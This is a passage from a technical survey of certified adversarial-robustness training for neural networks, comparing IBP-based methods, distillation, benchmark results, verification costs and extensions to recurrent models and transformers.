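At $\epsilon = 0.1$, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, both methods kept more neurons active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the share of active neurons at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did.

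The share of active neurons is therefore a poor measure of over-regularisation, because a network can have few active neurons on each image and still use all of them across the dataset. Mao and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether training can keep neurons active when the task requires them. They consider this problem unsolved at large radii.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

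Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two methods from 2026 use them as teachers. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to predict the labels and to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values. Both methods use a teacher with the same architecture as the student, so the aim is better accuracy rather than a smaller network.

De Palma adds a distillation term to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The term compares the student's features, the values that enter its last layer, with the teacher's features at the clean image. For each feature, it mixes the student's value under attack with each of the two IBP bounds, using the same $\alpha$ as CC-IBP. It then penalises the larger of the two squared distances from the teacher's value. Suppose a feature is 1 under attack, its IBP range is $[0, 3]$, and the teacher's value is 1.2. With $\alpha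 = 0.1$, the mixed range is $[0.9, 1.2]$ and the term is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. With the full IBP range, the term would be $1.8^2 = 3.24$.

The table gives averages over six runs.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP clean | CC-IBP certified | CC-Dist clean | CC-Dist certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
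| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

All the gains except that in certified accuracy at 8/255 are larger than the uncertainty between runs. The teachers are almost impossible to certify on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, a verifier proved the teacher robust on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and its student robust on 64.4%. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

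At 2/255, increasing the strength of the distillation term steadily improved clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. De Palma compares this with the effect of $\alpha$. Pulling the student towards a network that a verifier cannot handle seems to be partly another way of weakening the IBP penalty.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, instead replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. With $P_t$ and $P_s$ for the class probabilities of the teacher and the student, it minimises

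$$(1 - \alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{attack}})\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The student learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Melis and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Ordinary labels reward ever larger margins. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, however, the best margin is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and the attack term gives the student no reason to exceed it.

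AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist, both distillation methods, in the same library with the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%, although CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy. The comparison used AD-CERT's settings for both methods, and De Palma's CC-Dist model had reached 64.60%, so most of the gap may come from the settings or the teacher.

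At 8/255, distillation does not solve the main problem, which is the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The AD-CERT teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and its student 53.69%. Their accuracies under attack were much closer, at 41.99% and 36.69%.

### Using the penalty against attacks

The IBP penalty can also help when nobody needs a certificate. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, applied it to fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack instead of PGD. This takes much less computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. On an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both prevented it.

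MTL-IBP worked poorly on a network this deep, where the IBP loss started more than $10^{10}$ times as large as in the shallower networks common in certified training. Suppose that the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss falls from $10^{12}$ to 100 during training. MTL-IBP would need an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-12}$ to keep its IBP term from starting larger than the attack loss, and the term would then have almost no effect by the end. The Exp-IBP loss with $\alpha = 0.1$ would fall from 15.8 to 1.6, because it responds to relative changes in the IBP loss. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both losses for certificates at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy with IBP as the verifier, while MTL-IBP reached practically none.

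They also proposed a simpler penalty, ForwAbs, which multiplies the absolute weights of all the layers:

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(2\epsilon\, |W_n| \cdots |W_1|\, \mathbf 1\big)_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is the total width of the IBP output box if every ReLU is on. It depends only on the weights and needs one extra forward pass. For $2x_1$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the width is 0.8 with the cancellation and 0.4 without it, so ForwAbs penalises the same redundancy as IBP. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty, even a strong one, didn't reduce the IBP loss to a comparable level.

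The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for a seven-layer network trained on a long schedule. N-FGSM is a one-step attack with added noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
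| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 8/255, pure IBP training is almost 11 points behind ten-step PGD, as one would expect from an excessive penalty. At 16/255 it leads, but by a margin within the variation between runs. At 24/255 it is ahead, even though the comparison measures only resistance to attacks and IBP uses no attack in training. The figures at 24/255 are low, considering that a network that always predicts the same class would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

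The benefit didn't carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, the IBP-based methods prevented catastrophic overfitting but still performed worse than PGD. On SVHN, N-FGSM worked on its own, but adding MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255.

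## Benchmark results on accuracy, verification cost and scale

Weakening the IBP penalty raised both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. However, most papers measured such gains with their own code, tuning and verifier, and copied the scores of competing methods from earlier work. To remove these differences, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with every method in their *CTBENCH* benchmark, tuned each method, and gave a complete verifier up to 1,000 seconds per test image.

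### Scores in a common set-up

Of the methods in the table, SABR applies IBP to a smaller box, STAPS does the same but replaces IBP with an attack in the last layers, and MTL-IBP mixes the IBP loss with an attack loss. Standard training reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
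|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 | 46.78% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 28.44% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

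On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255, while MTL-IBP lowers it by 12.5 and 37.0 points. At 8/255 the two networks resist attacks about equally well, with adversarial accuracies of 35.93% for PGD and 36.02% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's additional loss of 24 points is therefore roughly the clean accuracy given up to make the robustness provable, although the PGD network may be less robust than its adversarial accuracy indicates.

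The zeros in the first row rest on little evidence. For each PGD network, Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed on the first ten test images. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in 18. De Palma's larger check is better evidence that the share of certifiable images is tiny. It certified 1.2% of 500 images for an adversarially trained network at 2/255.

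Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little. Over three training runs at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP, 34.97% for SABR, 35.32% for STAPS and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.62 points. Only CROWN-IBP, at 32.49%, clearly differs from the rest. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by more than eight points, far more than the variation between runs.

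Better tuning of IBP accounts for much of the narrowing of its gap to newer methods at large radii. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, an earlier paper had reported 93.10% certified accuracy for IBP. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning gave 93.80%. The best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

The search also covered an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, in addition to the IBP loss. The best coefficient for this penalty was zero for every certified method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and small but positive in the other settings. The zero would fit with the IBP penalty already regularising strongly at 8/255, but the best coefficient was positive on MNIST at 0.3, where IBP also trains at a large radius.

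### Tracing the whole trade-off

A method's clean and certified accuracy depend on how the experimenter chose to trade one off against the other. The original results for MTL-IBP at 2/255 were 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while *CTBENCH* reports 78.82% and 64.41%. Neither result is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues point out that some researchers tune for certified accuracy and others for the sum of the two accuracies, while most don't state their goal.

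They propose comparing whole trade-off curves instead. A network belongs on the curve, or Pareto front, if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. For each method and dataset, they trained 300 networks with settings chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next settings. Complete verification of all 300 would have taken too long, so they used faster, incomplete verifiers during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting front.

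The rank correlation between the low-compute score and the final certified accuracy averaged 0.76 over the 12 combinations of method and dataset, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the search may have missed better networks. These correlations cover only networks on the front, whose scores are close together, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

The table gives one retuned network for each method, with the change in percentage points from the *CTBENCH* result in brackets.

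| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% (+1.7) | 55.99% (0.0) | 50.98% (+2.5) | 35.35% (+0.1) | 32.12% (+5.4) | 21.60% (+1.8) |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% (+8.7) | 60.94% (+3.8) | 52.47% (+4.2) | 34.41% (+1.8) | 30.82% (+2.4) | 22.20% (+0.1) |
| SABR | 80.15% (+2.3) | 64.44% (+0.8) | 56.06% (+3.4) | 34.26% (−1.1) | 42.10% (+11.5) | 27.42% (+6.5) |
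| MTL-IBP | 79.87% (+1.1) | 64.54% (+0.1) | 54.18% (−0.1) | 35.27% (−0.1) | 39.75% (+3.8) | 30.67% (+2.9) |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained the most on CIFAR-10, though not all of the gain comes from tuning. Mao and colleagues had used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies more images than AD-CERT, the 2026 distillation method, which reached 28.19%.

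The gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP come partly from the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Mao and colleagues trained both methods with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. Kaulen and colleagues let the coefficient vary and found that more weight on the ordinary loss gave better trade-offs. For three networks on the IBP front at 2/255, their settings imply these final coefficients:

| Final λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
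|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 0.49 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 0.82 | 69.18% | 55.99% |

The coefficient $\lambda$ acts here as the regularisation view predicts, but most of its range offers a poor trade-off. Raising it from 0.11 to 0.82 lowers clean accuracy by six points and raises certified accuracy by less than two. Other settings, such as the training radius, also differ between the three networks, so $\lambda$ is not the only cause of these changes.

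SABR and MTL-IBP have complementary strengths at small radii. In the *CTBENCH* scores at 2/255, SABR has lower clean and certified accuracy than MTL-IBP, but along the full fronts it is generally better for high clean accuracy. One SABR network reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, at 79.10% clean. The same pattern appears on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods, with IBP and CROWN-IBP at the high-clean end and SABR and MTL-IBP at the high-certified end, but the differences are modest.

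### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field usually choose settings by test-set scores, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results to keep them comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images held out for validation. The networks chosen this way gave a strictly worse front for every method at 2/255, and a front that was worse almost everywhere at 8/255.

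The published figures, including those in both tables above, therefore overstate how well the networks do on new images. Choosing the best of 300 networks by test score favours those that scored well by chance, especially since each setting had only one training run during the search. For this reason, Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant. Holding out images also leaves fewer for training, which could explain part of the gap.

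### Stalled progress at large radii

The certified accuracy of IBP-type training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by less than one percentage point in five years. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% in 2021. The best network in the 2026 retuning reached 35.74%, and Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% with AD-CERT in 2026. The gain is larger at 2/255, where AD-CERT reached 65.08%, compared with 52.85% for the IBP training of Shi and colleagues.

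Networks can do better on this task than the stall suggests. SortNet, whose layers are 1-Lipschitz by construction, reached 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255 in the figures that Melis and colleagues collected. Its certified accuracy is more than four points higher than that of any IBP-trained ReLU network in their comparison, at a similar clean accuracy. The advantage is specific to this setting, since SortNet's certified accuracy was well below MTL-IBP's at 2/255 (56.94%) and on TinyImageNet (18.18%).

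### The cost of a weaker penalty

Weaker penalties shift work from training to verification. Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with two quick verifiers and with the complete verifier MN-BaB:

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
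| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Replacing the complete verifier with IBP, which takes about as long as two predictions, costs the IBP-trained network under two points of certified accuracy but removes almost every certificate for the MTL-IBP network. Anyone who needs certificates quickly, for instance for each new input to a running system, would do better with the IBP-trained network, despite its lower benchmark score.

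On one GPU, the MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train and 75 hours to verify on the 10,000 test images. The IBP network took about 3 hours to train and 36 hours to verify. The choice of complete verifier matters little by comparison, since MN-BaB and OVAL gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255.

Verification took even longer for Kaulen and colleagues, who had to check every network on each front. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the 11 SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. The average was 52 seconds per image, so at most about one image in 20 can have run to the limit, and these few images account for most of the total. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the time to 227 hours, and for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208. The paper describes this as a more than tenfold reduction, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold one. Certified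 accuracies fell somewhat at the shorter limit, but almost the same networks remained on the front, so the long limit is hardly needed for choosing between methods. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify more images.

### What makes the costs grow

Li and colleagues summarise how verification costs grow for a network with $l$ layers of $w$ neurons each:

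| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | $l w^2$ |
| Linear relaxations | $l w^3$ |
| Complete verification, worst case | $2^{lw}$ |
| Randomised smoothing with $S$ samples | $S\, l w^2$ |

Doubling a network's depth doubles the computation needed for interval bounds and linear relaxations, but squares the worst-case number of cases a complete verifier must check. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by four for interval bounds and by eight for linear relaxations.

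Trained networks are far from this worst case because a verifier has to split cases only for unstable neurons, and training at 2/255 leaves few of them. Mao and colleagues estimate that 1.0% to 1.3% of neurons are unstable in the IBP-trained network and 1.5% to 3.4% in the MTL-IBP network.

This may be why, in the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues, training time increased with depth much more regularly than verification time did. Tuning MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 114 hours with five layers, 237 with seven and 340 with nine. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, verification averaged 9 seconds for the five-layer networks and 14 for the nine-layer ones. Narrow seven-layer networks averaged 17 seconds, more than the wide ones. Each average covers only the few networks on one front, so small differences may be due to chance.

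The number of classes matters wherever a method treats each rival class separately. A verifier must prove nine margins positive for an image in CIFAR-10 and 199 in TinyImageNet. CROWN-IBP normally needs a backward pass for each class, and loss fusion removes this dependence, leaving a total of about four times the cost of ordinary training. TAPS attacks the later layers once for every class. If a full training step takes time $T$, the IBP part of the network accounts for $t$ of it, there are $K$ classes and the attack takes $M$ steps, then one TAPS step takes

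$$2t + K(M+1)(T - t).$$

With $M = 1$ and a quarter of the network under attack, this is $6.5T$ for 10 classes and $101.5T$ for 200. MTL-IBP takes $(M+2)T$ for any number of classes.

Each pass through the network takes more computation for larger images. IBP and MTL-IBP use a fixed number of passes, so their computation grows with image size no faster than that of ordinary training. Wong and Kolter's original bound requires one pass per input value, or 784 passes for an MNIST image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph.

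### How far each family reaches on ImageNet

ImageNet scores differ in the norm used as well as the method, and a certificate for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers a different set of images from one for a max-norm radius of 8/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a corner of the max-norm box is $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ from the centre in Euclidean distance, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. The $\ell_2$ ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the box allows. Neither set contains the other, so a higher score under one norm does not show which network is more robust.

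In the first version of their survey, in 2020, Li and colleagues listed randomised smoothing as the only approach that had scaled to ImageNet. Interval bounds, most linear relaxations and Lipschitz methods had scaled to TinyImageNet, and complete verifiers to CIFAR-10.

IBP-type training has since made modest progress on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a max-norm radius of 1/255, De Palma's CC-Dist reached 14.12% certified and 28.62% clean accuracy in 2026, compared with 6.13% and 15.96% for Gowal and colleagues' early IBP network.

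Lipschitz networks now work on ImageNet too, mainly with $\ell_2$ certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) deterministically trained networks with up to a billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the usual seven-layer network for IBP. This is a counterexample to the claim that no scalable deterministic training method exists for norms other than the max norm, which is why Mao and colleagues limit their benchmark to that norm. The claim is fair for interval methods, because an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1, a common size in work on smoothing, contains images in which any one pixel value has changed from 0 to 1, so the smallest box around it contains every possible image.

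Randomised smoothing can use the largest and most accurate classifiers. The computation needed for its $\ell_2$ certificates grows with network size at the same rate as for ordinary prediction, but each certificate takes many thousands of predictions.

A direct comparison is possible where both methods have max-norm certificates. Mao and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 results beside those of adaptive randomised smoothing, a 2024 method, at its best noise level for each radius:

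| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 51.98% | 14.57% |
| IBP | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 35.41% |

Smoothing falls behind most at the larger radius, which agrees with the theorem that its useful max-norm radius shrinks as the number of input values grows.

### Recurrent models

Verifying models that process text or other sequences takes more computation as the input gets longer. Most verifiers treat each step of a recurrent network as another layer, so a 4,000-word text produces a network thousands of layers deep. Xie and Alanwar avoid this by computing intervals that hold however many times a perturbed passage is repeated before the text being classified. The amount of computation depends on the length of the passage but not on how often it is repeated.

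Their work also exposes a way for training to reduce the IBP penalty without improving robustness. Take a state value that updates as

$$h_{\text{new}} = a h + (1 - a) x,$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. If each input $x$ has an interval of radius $r$, the radius of $h$ after $n$ steps is $(1 - a^n) r$. On a document of 512 words, this is $0.99r$ for $a = 0.99$ but only $0.05r$ for $a = 0.9999$. On an unlimited input it reaches $r$ in both cases. Training on short documents can therefore lower the penalty by slowing the updates, and the full width of the interval reappears on longer inputs. Xie and Alanwar prove that this can happen in Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified recurrent network.

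Their remedy is to compute the penalty on the interval for unlimited repetition. They tested it on film reviews, with an attacker who can replace each word with one of up to eight near-synonyms. A minGRU-type model trained this way, with a cap on how slow its updates could be, had 83.7% clean accuracy. For 72.2% of documents, its prediction provably stayed the same for any number of repetitions. Mamba was harder to train, and its clean accuracy was below 78% in two of three runs.

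These results are far from applying to practical language models. The networks have two layers of width 64, and the certificate covers one repeated passage at a time. The researchers could certify no documents when they allowed any sequence of eight different words as context. After 4,096 neutral words, the capped models also retained no detectable trace of the document.

IBP gives worse results on older recurrent designs. In LSTM and GRU networks, the radius it certified for a change to one word fell by a factor of at least 8,000 within 16 steps, and it certified nothing from 128 steps onwards. CROWN did much better at 64 steps, but took about 160 to 180 seconds per bound even on these small networks.

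### Transformers and language models

Verifiers exist for small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they handle only fixed-length inputs. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, describe full certification of models the size of BERT as currently infeasible. BERT, a 2018 language model, is tiny by present standards.

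They therefore measured only resistance to attacks when they applied certified training to a BERT-based classifier of film-review sentences. The training perturbed the model's internal representation of each sentence rather than the words. Under an attack that substitutes synonyms, accuracy was 28.4% with their method and 16.8% with certified training for the max norm alone. The improvement is evidence about the penalty, but neither figure guarantees robustness.

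Smoothing can be applied to a large model without analysing its layers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies it for models that combine images and text. The guarantee then covers noise in the continuous input, such as an image, but not arbitrary rewording of the text.

### What a norm ball leaves out

A certificate for one norm may give little protection under another. Jiang and colleagues trained the usual seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a version of SABR for the max norm, a similar method for $\ell_2$, and two methods that combine the norms. The $\ell_1$ norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

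| Training | Clean | Max norm, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 1.0 | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Combined, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Combined, by fine-tuning | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The zeros are certified accuracies, so they don't mean that an attack would succeed on every image. Still, the max-norm network is certified robust to all three kinds of perturbation on only one image in 28. Training from scratch on the combined loss raises this to about one in four but lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning raises it slightly more but lowers clean accuracy by 11.6 points.

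Many ordinary changes to an image fall outside all of these balls. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves its edges, so some pixels change from dark to bright even though the content is the same. Specialised verifiers can certify such transformations by treating the angle as the input that varies. For rotations of up to two degrees combined with slight shearing, they certified 33.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the max-norm network, none for the $\ell_2$ network and 41.4% for a network trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. An attacker who can overwrite a patch of 2 × 2 pixels is harder to certify against. Neither single-norm network had any certified CIFAR-10 images, and the best combined method certified 16.0%.

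Certified training can also change a network's accuracy on corrupted images that no certificate covers. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Certified training improved accuracy on many of them but reduced it under brightness changes, which shift every pixel together and move the image outside the small ball around the original. The methods with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images.
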